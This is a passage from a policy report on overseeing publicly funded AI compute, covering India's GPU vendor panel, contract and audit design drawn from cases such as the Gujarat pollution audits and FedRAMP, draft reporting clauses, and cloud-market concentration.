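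India already allows price cuts, since vendors can bid at or below the L1 price each quarter. Telecom Live's *Nvidia B200 GPU prices fall 10% in IndiaAI tender* (2026) reports that the hourly rate for a B200 dropped from Rs 323 to Rs 290.70 between the third and fourth rounds, and that executives at some qualified bidders doubted such prices could last. There is no obvious way for the L1 price to rise again. A vendor whose electricity bill rises has to cut other spending, and monitoring is the one thing it could cut that no customer would miss. An index would ease that pressure, although neither version of the model deals with quality.

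Gur and colleagues also advise against letting a winner declare itself out of stock when a sale would lose money, because its bid would then barely commit it to sell. India's plan to encourage vendors to sell abroad at higher commercial rates tempts them to do this, so an overseer would need to know how many chips each vendor had actually set aside.

### When the requirements change

Bajari and Tadelis (2001), in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, compared two ways of paying a contractor. Under a fixed price, the contractor keeps any savings, so it holds costs down, but changing the job requires a costly renegotiation. Under a cost-plus contract, the buyer pays the contractor's actual costs and a fee, so changes are easy but the contractor has little reason to economise. They conclude that fixed prices suit simple projects and cost-plus contracts suit complex ones, where the buyer cannot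 describe everything in advance.

A government can specify in advance the GPU-hours it wants to rent, but not all the oversight they will need. Since India published its tender in August 2024, researchers have built classifiers that recognise training from a chip's power and load readings, and the US has begun to require checks for Chinese ownership at data centres abroad. India could not have written either into the tender. If it now wanted telemetry from a vendor whose price was already fixed, it would have to negotiate for it.

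Such bargaining is expensive in other industries. Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis (2014), in *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, found that renegotiating highway paving contracts added significant costs on top of the cost of the work. Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis (2009), in *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement*, concluded from private building contracts in northern California that auctions may do badly when projects are complex, designs are incomplete and bidders are few. Auctions may also discourage buyers and sellers from talking. That would be a loss here, since a vendor's engineers probably know better than the ministry which records are worth keeping.

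A government could auction GPU-hours at a fixed price and pay for monitoring at cost. Vendor B would then gain nothing by leaving monitoring out of its bid. It might overcharge for monitoring instead, so someone would have to check the invoices, but the harm would be limited because monitoring is only a Rs 3 item. No compute programme seems to have tried this.

### Would ownership be better?

The economic case for public ownership comes from *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997) by Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, which uses prisons as its main example. A private contractor that finds a cheaper way to work keeps the saving, even if the change harms quality in ways the contract doesn't cover. A public manager keeps little of the saving, and so has less reason to make such cuts but also less reason to make improvements. Public provision therefore makes most sense where cost-cutting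 would do serious harm that no contract can prevent and where innovation matters little.

In a 2010 study of American cities, Jonathan Levin and Steven Tadelis found that cities were less likely to contract out services whose performance was hard to specify and monitor. This fits the theory, but it shows only what cities chose, not that their own employees did those jobs better.

The argument fits some parts of compute monitoring better than others. A contract can require job logs, a retention period and ownership checks, and an inspector can test for all of them. It cannot easily require a vendor's staff to notice or care that a climate project's jobs look like language model training. Public ownership should help most with that kind of alertness. But innovation also matters a good deal, which favors private ownership, because chips improve quickly and private firms are generally faster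 at buying and installing them.

Owning the compute gives a government the usage records, but it doesn't ensure that anyone has a reason to review them. A public manager who gains nothing by cutting monitoring also gains nothing by doing it well. Public clusters in Europe and America offer some support for this. They keep detailed logs because they need them to allocate machine time, but their published rules don't provide for routinely comparing jobs with project descriptions.

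The other difficulty is that buying well takes skill. *Cost Overrun and Procurement Competence in Sweden* (Spagnolo, 2020) lists what a competent public buyer has to do: work out what it needs, balance risks and incentives in the contract, monitor the contractor, and manage the contract through unforeseen events. Owning the machines wouldn't remove the need for these skills, because a government would still have to buy the chips, building work and maintenance, and then run the cluster as well. The passive waste that Bandiera and colleagues found came from poor management inside public bodies. A ministry without the staff to check a vendor's logs probably couldn't interpret the logs from its own cluster either.

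### Three years or five

Places on India's panel last 36 months and guarantee no particular amount of work. After bidders objected to short contracts, the government planned to buy five years of GPU time on 10,000 new chips, Business Standard reported.

Five years is also long by commercial standards. In November, Yadav reported in *E2E Networks Bags ₹136 Crore International Order* that a foreign AI model developer had committed to E2E, one of the panel's vendors, for 36 months.

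The plan moves the risk of weak demand from the vendors to the government. At the panel's average price of Rs 115, the 438 million GPU-hours would cost about Rs 50 billion, more than the Mission's whole compute budget of Rs 45.6 billion. Users would repay part of that, but only for the hours they used. The Takshashila Institution found that about 38 per cent of the panel's chips were in use. At that rate, the government would spend about Rs 31 billion on idle machines. It would also be committed to today's price even as newer chips made that price look expensive, unless the contract included some form of the price adjustments recommended for framework agreements.

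Long contracts make it easier for vendors to invest in monitoring. If a vendor with 1,000 chips has to spend Rs 50 million on a reporting system, that adds about Rs 5.70 to the cost of each GPU-hour when spread over one year of full use, but only Rs 1.14 over five years. A vendor on a short contract with no guaranteed work might reasonably refuse to build one.

But the government loses bargaining power once it awards the contract. Before the award, several vendors are competing for a very large order, and the government can ask for almost any reporting. Afterwards it has to deal with the vendors it chose. It also loses the threat that worked so well at Acea, because a vendor with five years of guaranteed sales has little reason to worry about the next auction. The vendor still depends on being paid, so the government keeps much more leverage if it pays monthly, after receiving usage records,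 than if it pays in advance.

The government also may not be a vendor's most important customer. Business Standard's *Yotta to order 50K Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs* (2026) reports that Yotta, the largest supplier in the panel's first round, plans to buy 50,000 of those chips and 45,000 of an earlier type. Even if Yotta won the entire latest round, the 10,000 chips involved would be only about a tenth of that total. A smaller vendor that had borrowed to serve the government would be much easier to persuade.

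Officials could still add oversight terms after an award, in roughly these ways:

- They could pay for them, which is simple but means negotiating with a vendor that has no competitor for that contract.
- They could use a clause, agreed at the start, that lets the government change its reporting requirements at a stated price or at cost.
- They could offer something in exchange, such as support for selling spare capacity abroad.
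- They could regulate all data centres, as India's computer emergency team did in 2022 when it required them to keep customer records. This reaches every vendor at once, whatever its contract.

The change clause seems the best of these options for a five-year purchase. It costs least if the government includes it before the award, while bidders are still competing on price. Adding large new duties later may also be unfair to the losing bidders, since one of them might have offered to do the extra work for less.

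The optional fourth year is the natural time to change the older contracts. The first vendors received their letters of intent in February 2025, so their 36 months should run out around early 2028. Officials could then offer the extra 12 months only to vendors that agree to report each job, but vendors will agree only if there is enough demand by then to make the extra year worthwhile.

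## How should a compute contract provide for audits?

A contract has to arrange for audits as well as ask for records, because a vendor that expects nobody to check its monitoring can skip it and underbid more careful vendors. The best evidence on how to arrange audits comes from audits of polluting factories in Gujarat, India.

### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat that could pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory used to hire and pay its own auditor. Safeguards included requiring auditors to get a new certificate every two years and barring them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. But a factory could reportedly buy a report for Rs 10,000 to 15,000, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly Rs 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the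 measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly chose about half of 473 plants, which then had audits on new terms for two years:

- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat Rs 45,000, compared with the Rs 24,000 or so that other plants reported paying.
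- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned Rs 52,500 per audit and the least accurate quarter earned Rs 35,000.

Under the old terms, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limit. The results for particulates (soot and dust) show that they tended to choose figures just below the limit.

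| Readings between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit | Old terms | New terms |
|---|---|---|
| In the auditors' reports | 73% | 39% |
| In the colleges' repeat measurements | 19% | 14% |

The new terms made auditors 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Some firms worked under both sets of terms at once and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from hiring better auditors. The factories' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28 per cent according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

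The experiment tested the four changes only as a package, so it can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on one another. For example, an auditor whose work nobody rechecks can still take a bribe, and one that needs the plant to rehire it still has a reason to be lenient. The regulator also had real power, and had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of these plants in the year before the study. A compute programme that never acts on its audits is unlikely to get the same response from vendors.

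Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state in 2015. Software now picks the auditor and the plant pays a fixed price, so a company can pay for its audit without choosing the auditor.

### What should the auditor check?

Audits can also push people towards whatever is hardest to audit. *Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2023) documents this in Chile, where the national audit office used a secret score to help decide which public bodies to examine. Bodies just above a cutoff were more likely to be audited than otherwise similar bodies just below it. The share of spending that went through auctions was 6.9 to 8.9 percentage points lower for bodies above the cutoff, and they made more direct contracts, in which officials simply pick a supplier. More than half of the extra direct contracts relied on the "emergency" exception, which is especially easy to abuse.

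The cause seems to have been the auditors' checklist. It contained 53 possible checks for an auction but only four to seven for a direct contract, so an official who ran an auction had many more chances to make a recorded mistake. In a later survey, 73 per cent of procurement officers thought the consequences of a recorded mistake were at least as bad as losing 5 per cent of a year's income. The effect had roughly halved by the second year, perhaps because bodies that had not yet been audited had heard about the checklist.

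Compute programmes could easily repeat this mistake. An auditor will probably find gaps in a vendor's five years of job logs, whereas a vendor with no logs gives the auditor few entries to criticise. Similarly, if auditors examine every invoice for purchased compute but ignore donated compute, officials have a reason to prefer donations, which leave the fewest records. (Nobody appears to have tested this for compute.)

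Gerardino and colleagues suggest equalising the number of checks, or looking harder at the reasons officials give for choosing the simpler procedure. For compute, an auditor could ask the same few questions about every project, whatever its source of compute:

- Do the hours in the logs match the bill or the award?
- Who controlled the organisation that used them?
- Did the jobs fit the project's description?

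A missing record should count as a failure. The auditor should also sample small awards, including those under 5,000 GPU-hours that IndiaAI approves automatically, because a developer trying to avoid questions would apply for those.

The audits in Chile did not change how much public bodies bought through framework agreements, which is mildly reassuring for vendor panels.

### The audits that governments already require

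Governments already audit the cloud companies they buy from, though mostly for security. In the US, a cloud service normally needs certification from FedRAMP, a federal programme, before agencies use it widely. The provider hires an assessor from a list of recognised firms. FedRAMP's *Independent Assessment Services* says this saves taxpayers money. Letting companies hire their own auditors failed in Gujarat, although FedRAMP supervises its assessors and can withdraw their recognition.

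Dudley and Burke (2026), in *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"*, describe the assessment of GCC High, Microsoft's cloud service for sensitive government data. According to a former FedRAMP reviewer, Coalfire and Kratos, two assessors Microsoft had hired, privately told FedRAMP in 2020 that they could hardly get the information they needed. FedRAMP had encouraged such warnings because it knew that assessors might not criticise a client openly. Kratos denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet, and Microsoft says it knew of no private warnings.

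A compute programme would be wise to complete its first audit before a vendor's machines run any of its projects, because a product already in use can be hard to reject. FedRAMP's reviewers stopped one review in October 2023, after 480 hours of work, and a 2024 internal report still recorded a lack of confidence in the product's security. FedRAMP authorised it anyway. The Justice Department had been using the product since 2020 and it had spread to other agencies and defence contractors, so a refusal would have been very disruptive.

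An unusually low payment from a provider to its assessor can also be a warning sign. In Gujarat, auditors charged less than it cost to take samples, which was a clue that they were inventing results. FedRAMP proposed in January 2026 to collect data on assessment fees but dropped the plan after companies objected that the fees were a private matter (*Outcome from RFC-0019 Reporting Assessment Costs*, 2026).

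India's IT ministry, MeitY, has its own testing body, STQC, audit a cloud company's data centres before the ministry lists the company's services, and again every year (*Inviting Application for Empanelment of Cloud Service Offerings of Cloud Service Providers*, 2020). The company pays the audit fee but cannot choose a lenient auditor. If it needs more than two repeat audits for similar faults, the ministry cancels its application.

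NICSI, a state-owned company that buys IT services for public bodies, keeps a panel of private security auditors for important government applications. NICSI's *Empanelment of selected Agency consequent upon finalization of Request for Empanelment* (2026) shows that these auditors joined by matching the lowest rate, as IndiaAI's compute vendors did. The rate is Rs 1.35 million for a medium-sized application, whatever the auditor finds. But the auditor can send its invoice only after it rechecks the repairs and submits a certificate that the system is secure. An auditor that refuses to certify may have to wait for its money, which gives it a mild reason to be lenient. The low rate may also tempt it to rush through the 282-point checklist.

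Britain's G-Cloud, a framework through which public bodies buy cloud services, relies more on financial records. Recent versions of its standard terms require suppliers to keep records of charges and delivery, including work by subcontractors, for seven years and to give the government's auditors access to them.

| Scheme | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | What the audit covers |
|---|---|---|---|
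| FedRAMP (US) | The cloud provider, from a recognised list | The provider | Security |
| STQC (India) | The ministry | The provider | Security of data centres and services |
| NICSI panel (India) | NICSI, which shares out the work | The government | Security of government applications |
| G-Cloud (UK) | The government | Usually the government | Charges and delivery |

None of these schemes checks a training run. The closest overlap is in the yearly checks under FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026), which for many providers cover event logging, log retention and incident handling. Assessors must inspect the systems themselves rather than rely on documents or screenshots. An overseer could therefore trust a certified provider's logs more, but the assessor does not compare them with what a customer said it would train. Assessors also could not add that check themselves,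 because FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* tells them not to enforce requirements missing from the published rules. A government that wants training runs audited has to write that into its own contracts.

### Six clauses

The draft below covers compute accounting, identity checks and training-run audits. No programme appears to use the whole set, and the numbers are suggestions.

1. Every month, the operator sends the programme a record of each job in a common format. It gives the project's identifier, the type and number of chips, the start and end times, and the measured utilisation.
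2. The operator keeps job records and customers' identity records for five years after a project ends, and detailed telemetry for two years.
3. An inspector whom the programme chooses and pays may examine the operator's records and machines on five working days' notice. Any user with more than 70,000 GPU-hours must also show the inspector its code, training data and checkpoints.
4. The operator tells the programme within 72 hours if it learns that somebody has stolen login keys or model weights, that records are missing, that a large customer has a new owner, or that a project's jobs clearly do not fit its description.
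5. The programme holds back 5 per cent of each payment until the operator passes a quarterly test. To pass, it must produce complete records for 20 jobs that the programme has picked at random.
6. The operator puts the same duties on any company that runs or resells the machines for it, and is liable if that company fails.

The table shows which designs could adopt each clause.

| Clause | Vendor panel | Compute credits | State-owned cluster | Main objection |
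|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage feed | Yes, as a condition of payment | Yes if the government buys the credits; donors would have to agree | Yes, and many sites already collect the data | Operators cannot always see separate jobs |
| Keeping records | Yes | The same | Yes, through the site's own policy | Privacy |
| Inspection | Yes | Yes for users; harder for donors | Yes, by an outside office | Trade secrets |
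| Notice of incidents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Vague definitions and false alarms |
| Money held back | Yes, if the government pays in arrears | Only for purchased credits | Only where an outside operator earns a fee | Small vendors' cash flow |
| Subcontractors | Yes | Donors may refuse | Yes | Large suppliers may refuse |

The usage feed should cost little, since operators already collect most of the data. Customers that run their own schedulers would have to submit the logs themselves, and the operator could supply machine readings to check those logs.

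A vendor might also leave jobs out of the feed. To detect this, the programme can compare the feed's total hours with the invoice and secretly run test jobs of its own. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical argument for this kind of test, in which the employer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. Running eight H100s for a day under a false project name would cost about Rs 22,000 at the Indian panel's average price, and the programme could then check whether the feed listed the job with the correct hours.

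A five-year retention period matches what India's cybersecurity agency already requires for customer records. Storage is a minor expense. Nine readings per chip every second, at four bytes each, come to about 1.1 terabytes a year for 1,000 chips, which is comparable to a single checkpoint of a large model. Privacy is a stronger objection to keeping records this long, particularly in the EU, where organisations may keep personal data only as long as they need it. The contract should therefore state why the operator keeps the records, and the operator should store people's names separately from the job logs and link the two by project identifier.

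The Gujarat design for choosing, paying and checking inspectors carries over fairly directly. The programme would pick a firm at random from a qualified pool, pay it a fixed fee from a common fund, and have a second firm repeat one audit in five. Repeating an audit should be easier than it was with factory smoke, because old job records should not change between visits. The difficulty may be the size of the pool, since few firms can audit a training run. With only two or three to choose from, the programme would soon send a vendor the same firm again.

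A small levy could pay for the audits. Half a rupee on each of the 438 million GPU-hours India plans to buy would raise Rs 219 million over five years, or about Rs 44 million a year. That would pay for 32 audits a year at NICSI's rate for a medium-sized application. Training-run audits need rarer skills. If they cost five times as much, the levy would cover six a year, probably enough for the largest projects.

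Inspecting code and training data requires a contract with the user, because the operator has no right to open a customer's files. The 70,000 GPU-hours in the draft are roughly what a developer would need on H100s to reach the EU's lowest compute threshold. Companies will object that inspectors could leak their secrets. Using a trusted cluster or a supervised reading room would reduce that risk. Compute donors are less likely to let a government inspect their data centres. A credit scheme could rely on the donors' records and inspect the users, who accept its conditions anyway.

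The notice clause needs its own definition of an incident. Cloud companies are used to reporting security breaches, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) notes that FedRAMP has just overhauled its rules on this. But a customer that trains a forbidden model on its own account has not breached security, so an ordinary breach clause would not cover it. The user's contract should also allow the operator to report such incidents, because the operator might otherwise fear a lawsuit. Staff will miss some mismatches between a project's description and its jobs, and the programme could measure how many by planting projects whose descriptions don't fit their jobs.

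Holding back part of the payment gives vendors a reason to comply with the other clauses. At Rs 115 per GPU-hour, the 5 per cent held back is Rs 5.75, nearly twice the Rs 3 that the earlier example assumed a vendor would save by not monitoring. A vendor with no logs would certainly fail the test, and one that had lost a tenth of its records would have an 88 per cent chance of failing (1 − 0.9^20). The programme also avoids the problem Rome's electricity company had, when slow courts made its penalties useless, because a buyer that already holds the money does not need to sue for it.

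A vendor with 1,000 busy chips would have about Rs 12.6 million withheld each quarter. That could hurt a small company that had borrowed to buy its chips, and laws against late payment may limit how long a public buyer can wait. Quarterly tests keep the delay short. Where there is no payment, as with donated compute or a university's cluster, the programme could withhold some of the user's hours until the user files its reports. It would need another way to put pressure on the operator, such as publishing the test results.

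Without the last clause, a vendor could move the machines and their logs to a company that had promised the government nothing. The clause matters most when one public body buys through another, as Gujarat's state IT company may do from vendors on the national panel. It would burden small resellers, which can rarely change a large cloud company's standard terms, but it needn't cover everyone in the chain. A landlord that supplies only the building and electricity has no logs to keep and would only have to let the inspector in.

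## How does concentration in the cloud market affect the oversight terms a government can get?

A government can't get even well-drafted audit clauses if the only suppliers big enough for the job refuse them. This could easily happen because a handful of companies dominate cloud computing. Concentration might also help an overseer, because those few companies hold most of the records.

### How concentrated the market is

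Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 per cent of infrastructure services (raw processing, storage and networking) in the UK and the European Economic Area in 2024, according to *Cloud services market investigation* (July 2025) by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). Google came third with 5 to 10 per cent. UK customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services that year, and AWS and Microsoft had for years earned returns well above their cost of capital.

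Economists often measure concentration with an index that adds up the squares of each company's percentage share, so a monopoly scores 10,000. The CMA's market share ranges imply an index between about 1,800 and 3,400 for infrastructure services in the UK. US merger guidelines classify markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The leaders have smaller shares worldwide. The research firm Synergy put Amazon at 29 per cent, Microsoft at 20 and Google at 13 in the third quarter of 2025, which gives an index of at least 1,400.

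These shares cover all cloud spending, and renting AI chips is a small part of it. The CMA found that few customers, mostly AI developers, rented AI chips. AWS, Microsoft and Google are strong in this business too, but specialists such as CoreWeave rent out large numbers of chips, and some developers train in their own data centres. A company's share of cloud spending is therefore a poor guide to its share of large training runs.

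### How customers become locked in

Fewer than 1 per cent of cloud customers change provider each year. The CMA blamed several obstacles:

- Providers charge "egress fees" for moving data out.
- Each provider's services have their own features and interfaces, so engineers may have to rewrite software, and staff often know only one platform.
- Microsoft sometimes charges AWS and Google more for software such as Windows Server than it charges customers of its own cloud.

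A customer will stay with its cloud provider as long as switching costs more than it would save. Suppose a start-up needs compute that a rival would sell for £200,000, but would have to spend £20,000 on engineers to switch. Its current provider can charge up to 10 per cent more than the rival without losing the start-up's business. The provider could use the same advantage to refuse other requests, such as one for better logs.

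AI training is probably easier to move between providers than most work. A team training a language model might have 10 terabytes of data and checkpoints. At ten cents a gigabyte, near the top of the usual list prices, moving them costs $1,000. The 737,280 GPU-hours in the earlier example would cost about $1.5 million at $2 an hour. Egress fees matter more for video models, since moving a petabyte would cost $100,000 at the same rate. A year-long chip reservation probably ties a team down more than any egress fee does. AI developers may be less captive than the low switching rate suggests, and the rate gives an overseer only weak evidence that a developer will keep a whole run with one provider.

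### Credits as a way of winning customers

Cloud companies give away compute to attract customers. A start-up spends its free credits on one provider's machines, and its engineers build on that provider's own tools because they cost nothing extra. When the credits run out, the start-up has to choose between paying full price and paying to switch providers.

Competition authorities disagree about how much harm cloud credits do. In 2023 the French competition authority distinguished ordinary free trials from the larger support programmes that big providers offer start-ups, and worried that smaller rivals could not match those programmes. A French law of 2024 then limited credits to one year and banned exclusivity conditions. The CMA heard similar complaints but decided that credits were not harming competition at the time, though they might if their value grew. *Compute for India* (Mohanty,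 2024) reports on meetings with Indian officials, founders and researchers, some of whom said that start-ups found it hard to move their data and that providers were not always transparent in how they used credits.

In January 2025, US Federal Trade Commission staff published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. In these deals, the cloud company invests in the developer, which commits to spend much of the money on that company's cloud. The staff warned that such deals could raise the developer's switching costs and give the cloud company sensitive technical information about its partner. That information could help the provider check the developer's training on an overseer's behalf, but the provider would hold a stake in the company it was checking. It would therefore be a poor choice for the verifier's role that *Governing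 Through the Cloud* gives to providers.

Public credit schemes could repeat the pattern on a small scale. NAIRR's donors supply time on their own machines, and a team that has spent 12 months building on one donor's machines will find it easiest to stay with that donor. Most NAIRR users are academics with short projects, who have less to lose by moving than a start-up with a product to run. Nobody appears to have tracked where users go when their allocations end.

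An overseer can no longer monitor a team once its public credits run out. The team may keep the same code and provider, but it becomes an ordinary private customer and the programme receives no more records. This happens sooner if a donor withdraws its credits. A team could also start a training run on public credits and finish it on a private account. CloudBank's users are less tied to one company because they can choose among four, although all four are large American firms. A programme could also require users to report any private hours spent finishing a model begun on public compute.

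### What regulators have changed

The CMA's inquiry recommended that its board consider giving AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would let the authority impose binding rules on them. The board chose milder measures, set out in the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026). Both companies agreed to let UK customers take their data out free for at least 180 days when they switch providers, up from 90 days at AWS and 60 at Microsoft. They also agreed to charge no more than cost for moving data between clouds that a customer uses together, and to connect their data centres directly to rivals'.

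By October, AWS and Microsoft had both dropped their switching fees and built direct links to rivals' data centres, starting with Google's (Stanciuc, *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more*, 2026). The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) still wanted them to make it easier to manage logins across clouds. In November it asked developers how easily they could switch (EconoTimes, *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers’ IAM and Kubernetes Use*, 2026), and it plans another update in spring 2027.

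On 8 December 2026 the European Commission named AWS and Microsoft's Azure "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, which sets special rules for dominant platforms. The companies have six months to comply, according to Novinky.cz's *Brusel označil nové gatekeepery. Amazon a Microsoft čekají přísnější pravidla* (2026). Amazon will appeal, and Microsoft has criticised Google's exclusion, according to El Folio's *La UE pone bajo vigilancia la nube de Amazon y Microsoft* (2026). In June, The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026) reported that neither service meets the Act's usual numerical thresholds.

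In its preliminary findings, summarised in TMTPost's *欧盟委员会初步认定AWS及Azure应被列为《数字市场法》守门人*, the Commission cited high switching costs and described Amazon's and Microsoft's AI tools and partnerships as decisive in business customers' choice of cloud. A year earlier, the CMA had found that AI played only a limited role in that choice. The market may have changed in between, since the CMA expected AI to matter more over time.

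The EU's Data Act covers cloud providers of all sizes and has applied since September 2025. Providers can require no more than two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave, and they normally have 30 days to complete the move. From 12 January 2027, they may not charge for switching.

The Act also requires the old provider to guarantee that it will erase the customer's data after the move, once the customer has had at least 30 days to retrieve it. This protects privacy but could hinder an audit of a training run. A developer could train a model halfway with one provider and then switch for free, and the first provider would have to delete the checkpoints and training data. The provider would presumably keep its invoices, but it is less clear whether it could keep every job log. The Act lets the provider and customer agree on a later erasure date, so a public programme could require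 one in its users' contracts.

### Few places to look, little power to bargain

Agreements with AWS and Microsoft would cover 60 to 80 per cent of cloud infrastructure spending in the UK and the European Economic Area. If 15 vendors had equal shares, an overseer would need nine to twelve agreements to cover as much. The CMA similarly argued that measures aimed at these two companies would directly benefit most UK customers and change conditions for the rest.

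This argument works less well for safety than for competition. Ordinary customers rarely choose a cloud provider to escape its rules, but a developer with something to hide would choose one outside the agreement. That would work only if the provider could host the run. At 40 per cent utilisation, a 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 3,200 chips of the kind in the earlier example, and quite a few specialist companies have that many. A run of 10^26 FLOP of the same length needs about 32,000, and far fewer companies could provide that many to one customer. Concentration should therefore help an overseer most with the largest runs.

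The opposing argument is that buyers get good terms by being able to go elsewhere, which a public body cannot easily threaten to do if switching would be expensive. According to the CMA's *Appendix K*, UK public bodies spent over £350 million on cloud hosting through G-Cloud in 2022/23, which may be at least 5 per cent of UK revenues. That makes the public sector a valuable customer, but each department chooses its own provider, so the public sector rarely acts as a single customer.

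Dependence can also weaken enforcement, as when FedRAMP approved Microsoft's government cloud despite its own doubts. British parliamentarians have raised related worries about strategic dependence and single points of failure. The CMA regards these as matters for the government.

Both arguments seem right, but one applies to regulation and the other to procurement. Having few providers mostly makes a regulator's work easier, because it can impose duties by law whether or not a provider wants the government's business, but it makes a buyer's work harder, because a buyer needs the provider to agree. Concentration therefore favours a government that is willing to legislate over one that relies on its contracts. A smaller country may find even legislation difficult, since a global provider could decide that its market is not worth the effort of complying.

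### Terms that governments have obtained

The British government's purchasing agency has signed memorandums with six large suppliers: AWS, Microsoft, Google, Oracle, IBM and Hewlett Packard Enterprise. The memorandums set minimum terms for all public bodies, such as bigger discounts for small departments. One public customer told the Competition and Markets Authority that the newer memorandums were better overall. This is good evidence that pooling demand gets public bodies better terms, at least on price.

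The Dutch justice ministry obtained something closer to oversight. In 2018 a consultancy it had hired found that Microsoft Office was breaching EU privacy law by sending data about its users to Microsoft. The ministry negotiated on behalf of about 300,000 public employees, and in 2019 Microsoft changed both the software and the contract. It then offered similar contract terms to business customers worldwide. The ministry could rely on privacy law as well as the size of its contract.

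The CMA got its concessions mainly by threatening to regulate. The law firm Steptoe's *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments* describes a trade in which the companies agreed to act and the CMA did not open the cloud investigation it had seemed to be preparing. The steps are non-binding, as Slaughter and May's *CMA announces actions on business software and cloud services* notes, but both companies agreed to write the new switching rights into UK customers' contracts.

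| Who asked | What they wanted | Leverage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK purchasing agency | Discounts and minimum terms from six suppliers | Pooled demand | Obtained |
| Dutch justice ministry | Less data collection by Microsoft | Pooled demand and privacy law | Obtained, then offered worldwide |
| CMA | Cheaper switching from AWS and Microsoft | Threat of binding rules | Mostly obtained |
| CMA | Fairer software licensing from Microsoft | The same threat | No material progress by March 2026 |
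| FedRAMP | Full security information from Microsoft | Power to refuse a product already in wide use | Approved it despite doubts |

The CMA responded to the failure on licensing by opening a formal investigation of Microsoft's business software. It has proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in that area, and its *Proposed decision* (2026) gives 13 February 2027 as the deadline for a final ruling.

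None of these governments asked a provider to report on what other customers were training. Such reporting might cost the provider little money, but it could damage its reputation for confidentiality. The British memorandums would be a natural place to try requesting it, starting with usage records for projects that the government subsidises.

Asking for oversight through memorandums has two drawbacks. Smaller cloud companies complain that the memorandums entrench the biggest suppliers, so this approach could add to the concentration that makes bargaining difficult. The government also gives up much of its leverage on individual contracts. Departments that use G-Cloud can buy directly without a competition. Cloud Compute 2, a newer framework, requires a competition, but departments generally still prefer G-Cloud.

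### Does a vendor panel spread supply?

India's panel has 15 vendors, but their shares are far from equal. Press reports in January 2025 credited Yotta with 9,216 of the 18,693 chips offered in the first round, or 49 per cent, which alone adds 2,430 to the concentration index. Even if the other nine bidders had split the rest equally, the index would have been about 2,700, which is within the CMA's range for cloud infrastructure in Europe. Fifteen vendors with equal shares would give an index of 667.

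The panel has since grown to more than 38,000 chips. If Yotta still had 9,216 of them and the other 14 vendors split the rest equally, the index would be about 1,000. The true figure is probably higher, since the other vendors probably differ in size and Yotta also reached the shortlist for the second round. Chips in use may be more concentrated than chips on offer, because requests go first to the lowest bidder for each type of chip.

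Some of the smaller vendors also rely on the global cloud companies. Inc42's *IndiaAI Mission* lists seven firms on the second-round shortlist, of which Vensysco and Locuz were working with AWS, Ishan Infotech with Oracle, and Netmagic with Google Cloud. If one of these vendors supplies its partner's machines, the partner will hold the logs, but India will have a contract only with the vendor.

The panel does even less to spread supply among chip makers. The government's first-round announcement listed about 14,400 Nvidia H100s and H200s, or 77 per cent of the chips on offer, for a concentration index of at least 5,900. An inspector can therefore read the same sensors through the same Nvidia software at most vendors. Only Nvidia would have to agree for the snapshot-logging firmware that Shavit proposed to reach most of the panel. But the US controls exports of Nvidia's chips, so it is much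 better placed than India to ask for such a feature.

Having many vendors makes the logs harder to combine. A consultant quoted in *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026) says leases for fine-tuning runs are limited to seven days. If the renewed lease goes to another vendor, perhaps because the first has no capacity left, an honest project's run could be split between two companies' logs.

Inspections also cost more when there are more vendors. One audit a year for each of 15 vendors would cost about Rs 20 million at the rate NICSI pays for a medium-sized application, nearly half of what the suggested audit levy would raise in a year. Large vendors can spread fixed costs over more GPU-hours. In its first year, the Rs 50 million reporting system in the earlier example would add Rs 0.57 to each GPU-hour for a vendor with 10,000 busy chips, and about Rs 5.70 for one with 1,000. Strict reporting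 duties could therefore drive out the small vendors that make the panel diverse. IndiaAI could avoid much of this by writing the reporting software once and giving it to every vendor, much as C-DAC does for the National Supercomputing Mission.

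## How much AI training does public compute cover, and would stricter checks drive users away?

Reporting duties on vendors, donors and public computing centres cover only the training that governments help pay for. That is a small share of the world's AI training, and it would shrink if users took their work elsewhere to avoid the duties.

### Programme totals in FLOP

The 9.3 million GPU-hours that ministers reported in July 2026 in *IndiaAI Mission* could have given all 237 projects together about as much computation as it takes to train one model at the EU's threshold for systemic risk. If every chip is an Nvidia H100 at 40 per cent utilisation, one GPU-hour provides 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP, so the total is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or 5.7 × 10^22 for the average project. The total would be 8.4 × 10^24 at 25 per cent utilisation and 2.0 × 10^25 at 60 per cent, and lower if many projects rented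 weaker chips.

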